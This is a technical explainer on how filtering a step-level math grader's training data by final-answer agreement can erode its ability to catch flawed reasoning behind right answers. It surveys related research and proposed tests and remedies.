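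Plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4% with 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Blending pairs of images and their labels during training, which makes a network less confident, cut the error rate to 7.2%. With only 500 labelled images, the error rate with blending alone was 32.1%. With so few labels, a batch of 100 images contained only one true label on average, so Arazo and colleagues set a minimum number of truly labelled images per batch, which reduced the bias further.

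An outcome filter partly protects a grader from confirmation bias, because it drops wrong-answer solutions in which the grader missed the error. But it keeps right-answer solutions whose errors the grader missed, so the bias can still build up in the cases that determine the catch rate. A grader trained only to agree with itself doesn't have even this partial protection, and Rahman and colleagues report in *ScalePRM* that training with direct self-consistency rewards collapsed after 150 steps.

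Filtering for agreement with a noisy label can work well if the noise is random. In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on labels with random noise added to protect people's privacy. They then kept only the examples where the classifier's prediction matched the noisy label, and retrained on those. This improved accuracy by 6.4% on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of image, and by 11.7% on a set of news articles. The procedure has the same form as the outcome filter, with the classifier's prediction in place of the grader's verdict and the noisy label in place of the outcome.

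It works because random mistakes have no pattern for the classifier to learn. It may not work for graders, because final answers repeatedly mislabel the same kinds of step, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0.

The proof by Das and colleagues also covers a narrower case than their experiments. It applies to one round of retraining on all the predicted labels, without the filter, and assumes that every original label was equally likely to be wrong. Their analysis shows that the first classifier makes more mistakes near the boundary between the classes. A second round would therefore train on unevenly spread errors, even if the original noise was random.

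### When agreement is evidence

The classic argument for trusting agreement comes from *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998). The task was to identify the home pages of university courses from two kinds of evidence, or views: the words on the page and the words in links pointing to it. Co-training fits one classifier to each view using a few labelled pages. Each classifier then labels the pages it is most confident about, and both learn from the enlarged set. Starting with 12 labelled pages, co-training reduced the combined classifier's error rate from 11.1% to 5.0%.

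Their theorem mainly assumes that each view is enough to determine the right label, given enough data, and that the views are independent once that label is known. Among course pages, for example, the words on a page must not help predict the words in its links. One classifier's mistakes then act as random noise in the other's training labels. If the first classifier wrongly rejects a share α of the true examples and wrongly accepts a share β of the false ones, the second can still learn the right rule as long as α + β < 1, provided that the rule belongs to a class that can be learned from randomly mislabelled examples.

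By that standard, final answers look like very good labels for sound reasoning. In the earlier example of 1,000 solutions, all 540 sound solutions had right answers, so α = 0. Of the 460 flawed solutions, 60 had right answers, so β = 0.13. If those 60 were a random selection of the flawed solutions, a grader trained on the outcomes alone could learn to find errors, and it would catch the 60 too.

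But the outcome meets neither assumption. A right answer can come from unsound reasoning, and the errors behind right answers are not a random sample of all errors. The grader in the example also finds 80% of the errors in wrong-answer solutions but only 50% of those in right-answer ones, so its mistakes are related to the outcome before retraining. The table shows how this affects a solution that passes both checks, meaning its answer is right and the grader finds no error.

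| Grader | Solutions that pass both checks | Flawed solutions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors whatever the answer | 525 | 12 (2.3%) |
| The grader in the example | 543 | 30 (5.5%) |
| Passes every right answer and fails every wrong one | 600 | 60 (10.0%) |

When the final answer is right, there is still a 10% chance that the reasoning is flawed. If a grader whose errors are independent of the outcome also approves the reasoning, that chance falls to 2.3%. If the grader just follows the outcome, its approval leaves the chance at 10%. Retraining a grader to match the outcome moves it towards the second case, so it agrees with the final answer more often, but its agreement is weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound.

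Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, explain why independence matters so much. Let h₁ and h₂ be the predictions from the two views, and Y the true label. If the views are independent given Y, then

I(h₁; h₂) ≤ I(h₁; Y),

where I is the information that one quantity carries about another. The predictions can then agree only to the extent that both reflect the truth. This makes it possible to bound a classifier's error rate by how often it disagrees with the other one, without any labelled data. A small labelled sample is still needed to work out which predicted class is which.

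The bound would be badly misleading for a grader and outcome in filtered data. Because the two never disagree there, the bound would suggest that the grader makes almost no mistakes, although it missed errors in 30 of the kept solutions in the example.

Even genuine co-training eventually stops helping. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, show that two classifiers must disagree substantially at the start to improve each other. As they exchange labels, they grow more alike and their error rates level off. Once they hardly disagree, the process becomes ordinary self-training, and continuing it can make them worse. In one experiment with very few labelled examples, disagreement rose for several rounds before it fell, so an early rise does not rule out a later decline.

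Unlike co-training, filtering by outcome changes only the grader. The grader's correct flags never change the outcome labels, so if the two converge, it must be because the grader moves towards the outcome labels.

### Where repeated retraining ends up

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse repeated rounds in which a model generates data, a verifier removes some of it, and the model retrains on the rest. They use linear regression, in which the model estimates a list of numbers, θ*, that relates inputs to outputs. The verifier's own estimate of θ* is centred on θ_c, and it accepts a data point only if the point is close enough to what θ_c predicts. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*.

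Their main theorem shows that the model's estimate converges to θ_c, not θ*, if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. Each round multiplies the distance to θ_c by at most ρ, which is less than 1, apart from random error that shrinks as the data grow. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster but does not change its limit.

Even so, a biased verifier can help at first, because filtering also reduces the random error in the original estimate. Suppose the first estimate is right on average but has an expected squared error of 4, each round halves the estimate's distance to θ_c, and there is enough data that new random error is negligible.

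| Expected squared error | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased verifier | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Verifier with a bias of 1 | 4.00 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1 |

With the biased verifier, the first two rounds of retraining remove most of the error, but the error then starts to rise, so a developer who stopped after two rounds would see only improvement.

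Yi and colleagues found similar patterns in experiments. In a simulated regression with a biased verifier, the estimates converged to the verifier's centre over 60 rounds. They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. The generator improved rapidly and then levelled off with a strong verifier, but levelled off sooner or got worse with weaker ones. Finally, they trained a small language model for 15 rounds to summarise news, using its own best summaries, which they chose by comparing them with human-written ones. It improved for several rounds and then levelled off.

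When a grader's training data are filtered by outcome, the final-answer check serves as the verifier, and the check's bias comes from flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Such solutions are much more common on Olympiad problems than on grade-school ones, so if the analogy holds, repeated filtering should stay useful for longer on grade-school problems.

The analogy is loose in two respects. In the regression, the model can match θ_c exactly, but a grader that scores each step before reading the answer can't match the outcome exactly, which should limit the drift. But the theorem also assumes that the filter keeps the same amount of data in every direction the model has to learn. An outcome filter keeps no examples that have both a flagged error and a right answer, so nothing in the kept data counters the drift in those cases. Yi and colleagues also caution that their theory assumes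 a single true set of parameters, which may not exist for language.

### Experiments with self-trained judges

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, retrained a judge over four rounds. Given an image, a question and two responses, their judge, based on Llama-3.2-11B, writes out its reasoning and picks the better response. To create pairs with a known winner, they had the model insert errors into its own captions and longer answers. For questions with short answers, they sampled 16 responses, took the most common answer as the winner and chose a different one at random as the loser. They kept a judgment only if the judge picked the intended winner whichever response came first, then trained the latest judge on the judgments they kept.

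The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks of such choices and on the part of each that tests reasoning.

| Round | VL-RewardBench | Its reasoning part | Multimodal RewardBench | Its reasoning part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.3% | 54.9% | 49.9% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 59.6% | 51.9% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.1% | 58.0% | 52.1% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 61.2% | 53.8% | 54.3% |
| 4 | 53.8% | 59.6% | 53.9% | 53.1% |

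Overall accuracy rose on both benchmarks, although it fell in round 3 on the first. The reasoning scores peaked in round 3, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the later fall on VL-RewardBench may reflect overfitting. The share of data that passed the filter grew from 19% to 43%. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because the share would also grow if the judge had learned some other way to predict the intended winner.

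More encouragingly, in a blind comparison of 20 examples, the written reasoning from later rounds was better in 55% of cases and the earlier reasoning in 10%. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on choices alone made a grader's reasons worse, but this result shows that such damage is not inevitable. With only 20 examples, though, the comparison could easily miss a decline in one kind of judgment.

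Lin and colleagues also tried using the known correct answers to decide the winners. Majority votes worked better, by an average of 8.6% on the reasoning part of VL-RewardBench and 9.5% on the visual question-answering part of Multimodal RewardBench. One reason is that more judgments passed the filter with majority votes. When the researchers cut the majority-vote dataset to the size of the correct-answer dataset, its advantage shrank but did not disappear.

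They suspect that some judgments picked the correct answer for bad reasons. In one example, the judge preferred a response for its style and overlooked an error in the other one. This weakness in the filter doesn't explain the remaining gap, because the filter ignored the reasons in both versions. Another possibility is that majority votes favour questions the model already answers fairly reliably, so its reasoning about them is more often sound.

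The study cannot show what happened to the catch rate. The two responses in each short-answer pair gave different answers, so the judge never had to choose between sound and flawed reasoning that led to the same right answer.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) reports results over 20 rounds of revision, not retraining. A solver writes a solution, a verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the solver tries again. The researchers used Qwen3-8B for both roles. They trained the verifier beforehand and trained neither model between rounds.

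The researchers compared several ways to train the verifier. Rewarding it only when its verdict matched the correctness of the final answer, which is the reinforcement-learning counterpart of an outcome filter, helped only slightly. Their own method combined this reward with a second kind of training, in which one copy of the model saw the reference solution and another copy learned to imitate its feedback without seeing the solution. On problems that the solver rarely got right, final accuracy was 27.4% with this verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On problems that the solver had never solved in 32 attempts, accuracy reached 5.5%, up to twice the result with an untrained verifier.

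Training on verdicts therefore leaves a verifier well short of its potential, at least on hard problems. To measure the value of the feedback separately, Wu and Raghunathan replaced every verdict with the true one. The trained verifier's feedback still added 3.2 percentage points over the untrained verifier's. But some of the trained verifier's feedback was still incoherent. In one case, it correctly rejected an answer about a slow watch but objected to the elapsed time of 140 hours. It then calculated the correct time as 140 hours.

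In the revision loop, a solver repeatedly worked against a fixed, flawed verifier. Without training, the verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. This resembles the drift towards a biased verifier in the regression theory, although here only the solutions changed, not the models.

These results provide little evidence about errors in solutions that reach the right answer, because the experiments measured only final-answer accuracy and all the published examples of the verifier's feedback concern wrong answers. As in beam search, catching a flaw in such a solution can lower accuracy, because the solver then has to revise the solution and may end up with a wrong answer.

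### A simple model of the catch rate

A small calculation shows what decides whether the loss grows. It is an illustration, not a description of any real grader. Let d be the current catch rate, c the rate at which the grader detects errors in wrong-answer solutions, and τ the fraction of that ability that transfers to right-answer solutions. Let w be the weight of the newly filtered data in each round of retraining. The next catch rate is then

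d′ = (1 − w)d + w × τ × c.

The first part is what the grader retains from before, and the second is what it learns from the filtered data. Suppose d starts at 0.5, c stays at 0.8 and w is 0.5.

| Transfer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.2375 | 0.20 |
| τ = 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.5875 | 0.60 |

The catch rate always moves towards τ × c. With these numbers, it falls if τ is below 0.625 and rises if τ is above it, as in a single round. The weight w affects only the speed, much as the verifier's strictness does in the regression theory. In this model, the loss grows for a few rounds and then levels off, and the catch rate reaches zero only if nothing transfers.

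But τ may not stay constant. As the catch rate falls, more flawed solutions stay in the data, labelled as sound, and training on them could reduce transfer further. If the catch rate rises, the opposite could happen.

Suppose τ rises and falls by the same amount as the catch rate, d. If τ starts at 0.55, the catch rate eventually falls to 0.20, compared with 0.44 if τ is constant. If τ starts at 0.70, the catch rate rises to 0.80 instead of 0.56. These opposite results would be hard to predict from the early rounds, because after three rounds the catch rates with constant and changing τ differ by less than 3 percentage points.

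Zhang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of τ for graders that score each step before reading the answer. Depending on the benchmark, the catch rate divided by the detection rate on wrong answers is 0.83 to 1.02 for their grader trained on agreement between a judge and rollouts, and 0.22 to 0.51 for the grader trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. So the same type of grader can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on its labels. But neither grader was trained on its own outcome-filtered verdicts, and the ratios come from a single round of training.

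These ratios also reflect both transfer and how hard the errors are to spot. To separate the two, researchers could take solutions with human-labelled steps and train two graders from the same base model, one on the full set and the other on what remains after an outcome filter removes every right-answer solution with a flagged step. If the second grader had a lower catch rate but detected errors in wrong-answer solutions equally well, the missing examples would probably be the cause. Researchers could calculate τ for the first round from the second grader's two rates.

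Finding out whether τ changes would then require several rounds in which the second grader labels new solutions, the solutions are filtered, and the grader is retrained on those that remain. Both rates would have to be measured against human labels in each round. The test set would need to be large, because even with all 521 of ProcessBench's flawed solutions with right answers, a catch rate near 50% is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way. The expected difference in catch rate between constant and changing τ after three rounds is smaller than that.

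## How can the loss be tested for and prevented?

A grader can lose its ability to find bad reasoning behind right answers while its usual scores stay level or even rise. To detect this loss, a developer needs right-answer solutions whose reasoning humans have labeled, and has to test the grader on them before and after each retraining. To prevent it, the developer needs an alternative to deleting the grader's flags on right answers.

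### Testing on right answers alone

Best-of-N accuracy barely distinguishes good step-level graders from bad ones. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten graders choose among eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and average accuracy on three benchmarks ranged only from 60.0% to 60.8%. The grader trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels scored 60.4%, and the 7B grader that Zhang and colleagues released scored 60.6%, although their average catch rates on ProcessBench are 3.8% and 53.9%, respectively. Overall F1 is more informative, but a moderate fall in the catch rate barely changes it.

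The catch rate needs to be reported with precision, the share of flagged solutions that really are flawed, because a grader that flags every solution has a perfect catch rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 solutions, the grader's precision is 53%. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports both precision and recall, which corresponds to the catch rate, on FlawedPositiveBench, a test set built from ProcessBench's right-answer solutions. Many of the models tested, including the 72B version of Zhang and colleagues' grader, had high recall but low precision, and they often flagged trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions.

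The catch rate can also fall after retraining only because the grader flags less readily. This is likely after an agreement filter, and lowering the threshold for flagging would correct it. To rule this out, the developer can set each grader's threshold so that it wrongly flags the same share of sound right-answer solutions, then compare catch rates. The grader in the example catches 50% of the flawed solutions while flagging 5% of the sound ones. A grader with no independent information that flagged 5% of the sound solutions would catch only 5% of the flawed ones.

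### Swapping the final answer

Another test is to change the final answer, leave the steps alone, and count how many verdicts change. Sun and colleagues did this by replacing correct answers with wrong ones, but a grader can reject the altered solution solely because of the new error.

The opposite swap, which replaces a wrong final answer with the right one, avoids this problem. Suppose the grader flags the expansion in the solution that expands 2(x + 3) = 14 wrongly and answers x = 5.5. The developer then changes 5.5 to the right answer, 4. The expansion is still wrong, and the last line no longer follows from the one above it, so the solution now has two errors instead of one. If the grader stops flagging the expansion, the right answer must have suppressed the flag.

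A grader that scores each step before reading the next passes the swap test automatically, even if it has learned from filtered data to ignore errors that seldom lead to a wrong answer. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, altered the later text of solutions and found that their grader, which works this way, gave the earlier steps the same scores.

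### Comparing the grader with an outcome grader

A developer can also train an outcome grader from the same base model and run both graders on pairs of solutions to the same problem. Both solutions in a pair reach the right answer, but only one does so by sound reasoning. The developer then counts how often each grader gives the sound solution the higher score. Guessing would give 50%, and the outcome grader may do better than that, since Uesato and colleagues found that outcome graders learn a good deal about steps. If the step-level grader starts well ahead and falls towards the outcome grader's level over several retrainings, it is losing its ability to detect flaws that the outcome grader misses.

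Without human labels, the comparison can't show why the two graders' scores grow more alike. The step-level grader may have begun to predict answers, or both graders may have become better at spotting errors.

### The PRIME benchmark

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a verifier accepts right answers with wrong derivations. The researchers started with over 7 million problems from university textbooks and exams in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and engineering. They kept those with a checkable answer that at least one of three strong models could reproduce, and had a range of reasoning models solve them. GPT-OSS-120B then judged every solution eight times, and the researchers kept only solutions on which its verdicts were split. Eighteen experts labelled the resulting 2,530 samples for whether the final answer was right and whether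 a sound derivation supported it.

In the paper's example, a solver has to find the area of a circle of radius 2. It uses the circumference formula, 2πr, and gets 4π, which is also the area.

The published scores imply that 429 of the samples, about 17%, have right answers but flawed derivations. The table shows results for six verifiers, all of which were given the reference answer, and its last row is calculated.

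| Verifier | Correct about the answer | Correct overall | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| xVerify-9B-C | 84.9% | 72.0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4% | 75.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8% | 77.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.0% | 79.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0% | 81.6% | 45.9% |
| A perfect outcome predictor | 100% | 83.0% | 0% |

CompassVerifier and xVerify are specialised models for comparing answers with a reference, and they behave much like outcome predictors. Even this benchmark's main score, overall correctness, can mislead. As the last row shows, a verifier that ignored the derivation but always judged the answer correctly would beat GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest overall score, 88.6%, so it must have detected at least about a third of the flawed derivations.

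GPT-OSS-120B's catch rate partly reflects how the samples were selected. The model had given split verdicts on every sample, so we would expect a rate near 50%. The selection also removed any flaw that all eight judgments missed, and a model could never learn to find those flaws from its own verdicts.

Wang, Guo and colleagues also used verifiers to reward solvers during training. When GPT-OSS-120B rewarded only right answers with sound derivations, an 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 41.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 37.1% when every right answer was rewarded. The same change raised a 14-billion-parameter solver's average from 43.2% to 47.1%, but lowered its score on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, from 41.3% to 31.6%. Across five verifiers, overall correctness on PRIME closely predicted the trained solver's performance (R² above 0.92). The verifiers' catch rates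 put the 8-billion-parameter solvers in the same order, so these results cannot show whether overall correctness or catch rate matters more.

The name also refers to an unrelated 2025 training method, Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards, which uses implicit graders of the kind described earlier.

### Which disagreements are worth keeping?

The case for filtering is that many disagreements are the grader's mistakes. In the worked example, the grader flags 57 solutions with right answers, and 27 of them are sound. A developer who keeps all 57 therefore trains the next grader on 27 false alarms and 30 correct flags. If a grader repeatedly marks unsimplified fractions as errors, a grader trained on its labels will learn to do the same.

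The share of flags that are wrong depends on the problems. ProcessBench found flawed reasoning in 3.5% of solutions with right answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and in 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad problems. If a grader caught 50% of flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones, 27% of its flags on right answers would be correct at the GSM8K rate and 91% at the Omni-MATH rate. Deleting those flags is therefore a reasonable precaution on grade-school problems, but on Olympiad problems it would mostly remove correct flags.

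The filter is much easier to defend for wrong answers than for right ones. A grader that passes a solution with a wrong answer has certainly made a mistake, but one that flags a solution with a right answer may be correct. A developer can therefore drop only the wrong-answer solutions that the grader passed. The table applies this one-sided rule to the worked example.

| Rule | Solutions kept | Correct verdicts | Catches kept | False alarms kept |
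|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 86.3% | 30 | 27 |
| Keep only agreement with the outcome | 863 | 96.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Drop only wrong answers that the grader passed | 920 | 93.8% | 30 | 27 |
| The same, with the 57 flags reviewed and corrected | 920 | 96.7% | 30 | 0 |

The one-sided rule requires no extra resources and achieves most of the filter's accuracy gain. It leaves the labels on right-answer solutions untouched, so they keep all their independent information. The remaining problem is distinguishing the 30 catches from the 27 false alarms.

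### Sending disagreements to a better judge

The direct solution is to have a person or a stronger model review each flag on a right answer. In the example, this takes 57 reviews per 1,000 solutions, or about two for each flaw found. Finding the 30 flaws that the grader missed would also require reading the 543 right-answer solutions it passed, or about 18 reviews per flaw.

This review is practical if a model does it. Ding and colleagues collected solutions with correct final answers from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and had Qwen3-32B mark the first error in each, or record that there was none. They used the resulting 85,000 examples to train a 4-billion-parameter grader by reinforcement learning. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. When the grader correctly flags a flawed solution, its reward is reduced by the distance between the step it names and the labelled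 step, divided by the number of steps. For example, if it names step 6 of 10 when the labelled error is in step 2, it gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. This lowers the expected reward for guessing.

The small grader outperformed Qwen3-32B on both FlawedPositiveBench and ProcessBench, whose labels come from people. This is good evidence that training on right-answer solutions with flagged errors works, although Ding and colleagues did not compare it with training on the same data after an agreement filter. When the grader was used to penalise flawed solutions with right answers during a solver's training, it added less than 20% to the training time, and the solver produced fewer such solutions.

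The reviewer should not be the model that wrote the solutions. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) compared checkers on the same solutions, with the same prompt and decision rule. Solvers rated their own derivations as sound about ten times as often as an independent checker did. Even an independent model can accept flawed reasoning when the final answer is right.

### Planting flaws

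A developer can also insert errors at known steps. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a chain of symbolic reasoning that a program has verified, put an error into one step and recompute everything after it. They check that the altered step does not follow from the earlier ones, then translate the chain into ordinary language. Graders trained on these examples chose better answers on logical reasoning benchmarks, and preliminary results suggest the training also helps them find errors in mathematics.

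But recomputing the later steps usually changes the answer. If the planted error is 2x + 3 = 14, the recomputed solution ends in x = 5.5, and a grader could learn from it without ever seeing a flawed solution with a right answer. To replace the examples that an agreement filter removes, the developer has to plant flaws that leave the answer unchanged. The developer could plant a second error that cancels the first, delete a necessary step, or keep only the altered solutions whose answers stay right. Sun and colleagues made many such solutions for their VAIR dataset, though they used them for testing.

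Planted flaws are easy to produce and come with exact labels, but they may not resemble real ones. A grader trained on solutions with deleted steps may learn to detect gaps and still miss a division by x that ignores the case x = 0. The test set should therefore contain errors that solvers made on their own.

### Hiding the answer

If a right answer biases the grader, an obvious precaution is to remove the answer. *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (2026), which tests reasoning about images that contain text, deletes the final-answer line before a model judges the reasoning. It also withholds the reference answer and instructs the judge not to assess whether the answer is correct. These steps are meant to stop the judge from crediting or faulting the reasoning merely because the answer is right or wrong.

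This takes almost no extra work, since a simple program can check the answer separately, but it gives limited protection. In the solution with two cancelling errors, the line before the answer is 2x = 8, from which the grader can easily work out the answer. A strong grader can also solve the problem itself and tell what answer the steps will reach.

It is better to hide the final answer from the model that supplies the labels, before any filtering. Hiding it only from a retrained grader does not repair the grader's training data, because the filter has already skewed the labels.

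### Symbolic checks

A program that recalculates a step gives the same result whether the final answer is right or wrong. It would mark 14 − 3 = 8 as wrong in the solution that ends in x = 4, while an outcome label or a rollout would mark it as correct.

In *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the solver writes each step as an operation from a list of more than 120, with its inputs, result and units. A program repeats the calculation and checks the units. In the circle example, it could detect that a circumference in centimetres is not an area. When the units match, it cannot detect a wrong formula or variable, such as an initial velocity used instead of a final one, so a trained grader judges the choice of formula and variables.

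To train this grader, the researchers had GPT-5.2 propose steps with the wrong formula or variable. A program then recalculated the results so that every step would pass the symbolic check. They made 140,000 such steps and paired them with 140,000 correct ones.

| Grader | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained grader alone | 68.8 | 47.8% |
| Trained grader with symbolic check | 74.2 | 51.5% |
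| Zhang and colleagues' 7B grader | 73.5 | 46.8% |

The symbolic check added 5.4 points of F1, which brought the system level with a grader trained on far more solutions. In a search over possible steps, the check rejected enough of them to cut the neural grader's workload by 28% and the search time by 22%. The ProcessBench results do not separate flawed solutions by final answer, so the effect on the catch rate is unknown.

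The main drawback is the preparation required. Someone has to write and maintain the list of operations, and Zi and colleagues expect less benefit in geometry and abstract mathematics. A separate model also has to extract the given quantities from each problem, and it extracted all of them in 95.2% of cases. Recalculation finds only calculation errors, so it would pass a division by x unless the program also checked that x is not zero. Full formal proofs would close such gaps, but translating research-level arguments into them still takes substantial resources.

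### Judging one alleged error at a time

A developer can check the flagged step itself instead of testing the flag against the final answer. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVERIFY, a system that does this. One model looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in progressively smaller pieces of it. Another model then receives the problem, the solution and a single alleged error, and decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It repeats each judgment, typically 16 times. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts for any one alleged error.

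The researchers compared this with a vote among 16 judgments of the whole solution, using GPT-OSS-120B in every role. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected when it rejected at most 5% of valid ones. Putnam100 contains problems from an American university competition, Hard2Verify contains competition problems with expert labels, and FirstProof-Eval comes from mathematical research.

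| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the whole solution | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Separate judgment of each alleged error | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| The same, with a trained judge | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set the thresholds on the test data, but they did the same for the voting method. OSVERIFY also did better on FirstProof-Eval at every matched token budget, so more computation does not explain the difference either.

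Most of these tasks ask for a proof, so they do not directly test whether the method still finds errors in the reasoning when the final answer is right. A case study tests this more directly. OSVERIFY, running on stronger models, reviewed 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in all of them that experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after correction, so OSVERIFY had found errors in papers whose main results were right. The study does not report how many false alarms the experts had to read.

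In the worked example, this method would replace the 57 deletions with 57 narrow questions. It can still lose information through the data used to train its judge. To produce those data, Nie and colleagues showed an untrained version of the judge the reference answer and had it assess each alleged error in an invalid solution five times. They kept an alleged error as a positive example only if the untrained judge called it serious at least three times, and discarded the rest. This is another agreement filter, and it removes real errors that the untrained judge fails to recognise.

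### Keeping the grader fixed

PROGRS, which Rezaei Ravari and colleagues introduced in April 2026, avoids retraining the grader at all. It changes how a solver learns from the grader's scores. The solver writes several solutions to a problem, and each gets a reward for its outcome plus a bonus based on its process score S. For a right answer, the bonus uses S itself. For a wrong answer, it uses

S − (the mean S of the wrong-answer solutions to that problem).

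The scores are therefore centred only within the wrong-answer group. In one example, a solver looking for the maximum of an expression in four variables wrongly assumed that all four were equal. The argument read well and scored 0.736. The mean score for wrong answers was 0.643, so its centred score was only 0.093.

Right answers keep their full scores, so a sound derivation gets a higher score than a flawed one whenever the grader can distinguish them. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also tried centring the right-answer scores, but this reduced performance.

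The process score also penalises sudden changes by dividing the solution into groups of three steps and marking down groups whose scores vary. A group with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has a mean of 0.70 but receives 0.47, so one bad step lowers the score more than it would in PROF, which uses a plain average.

The table shows accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter solver. DAPO is the same kind of training with outcome rewards only.

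| Training | Solutions per problem | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 8 | 68.4% | 48.8% | 31.3% | 12.3% |
| DAPO | 16 | 69.7% | 52.0% | 32.0% | 8.0% |
| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9% | 59.0% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| PROGRS without centring | 8 | 67.8% | 54.0% | 30.8% | 8.3% |

Without centring, using the grader's scores lowered accuracy on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The paper argues that centring makes training less noisy without changing its average direction. That cannot be the whole explanation, because centring also removes a bonus shared by all wrong answers. Such a bonus makes wrong answers as a group more likely, so removing it changes the average direction too, which fits the large effect on accuracy.

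With four solutions per problem, PROGRS reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 63.0% for a version that discarded solutions with unstable step scores. PROGRS also scored higher than PROF's published results on four of five benchmarks, but lower on Minerva Math (22.4% against 30.0%). The two methods' training also differed in other ways. The gains were less consistent with a 7-billion-parameter solver, where PROGRS reached 57.0% on AMC 2023 and one of the DAPO runs reached 66.0%.

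PROGRS needs fewer solutions per problem, but a 7-billion-parameter grader must score each one, and the paper's efficiency figures leave out that computation. The results all measure final answers, so they do not show whether the solver's reasoning became sounder. The grader keeps its independent information only because it stays fixed. If a developer later retrained it on its own filtered verdicts, centring the solver's rewards would not preserve that information.
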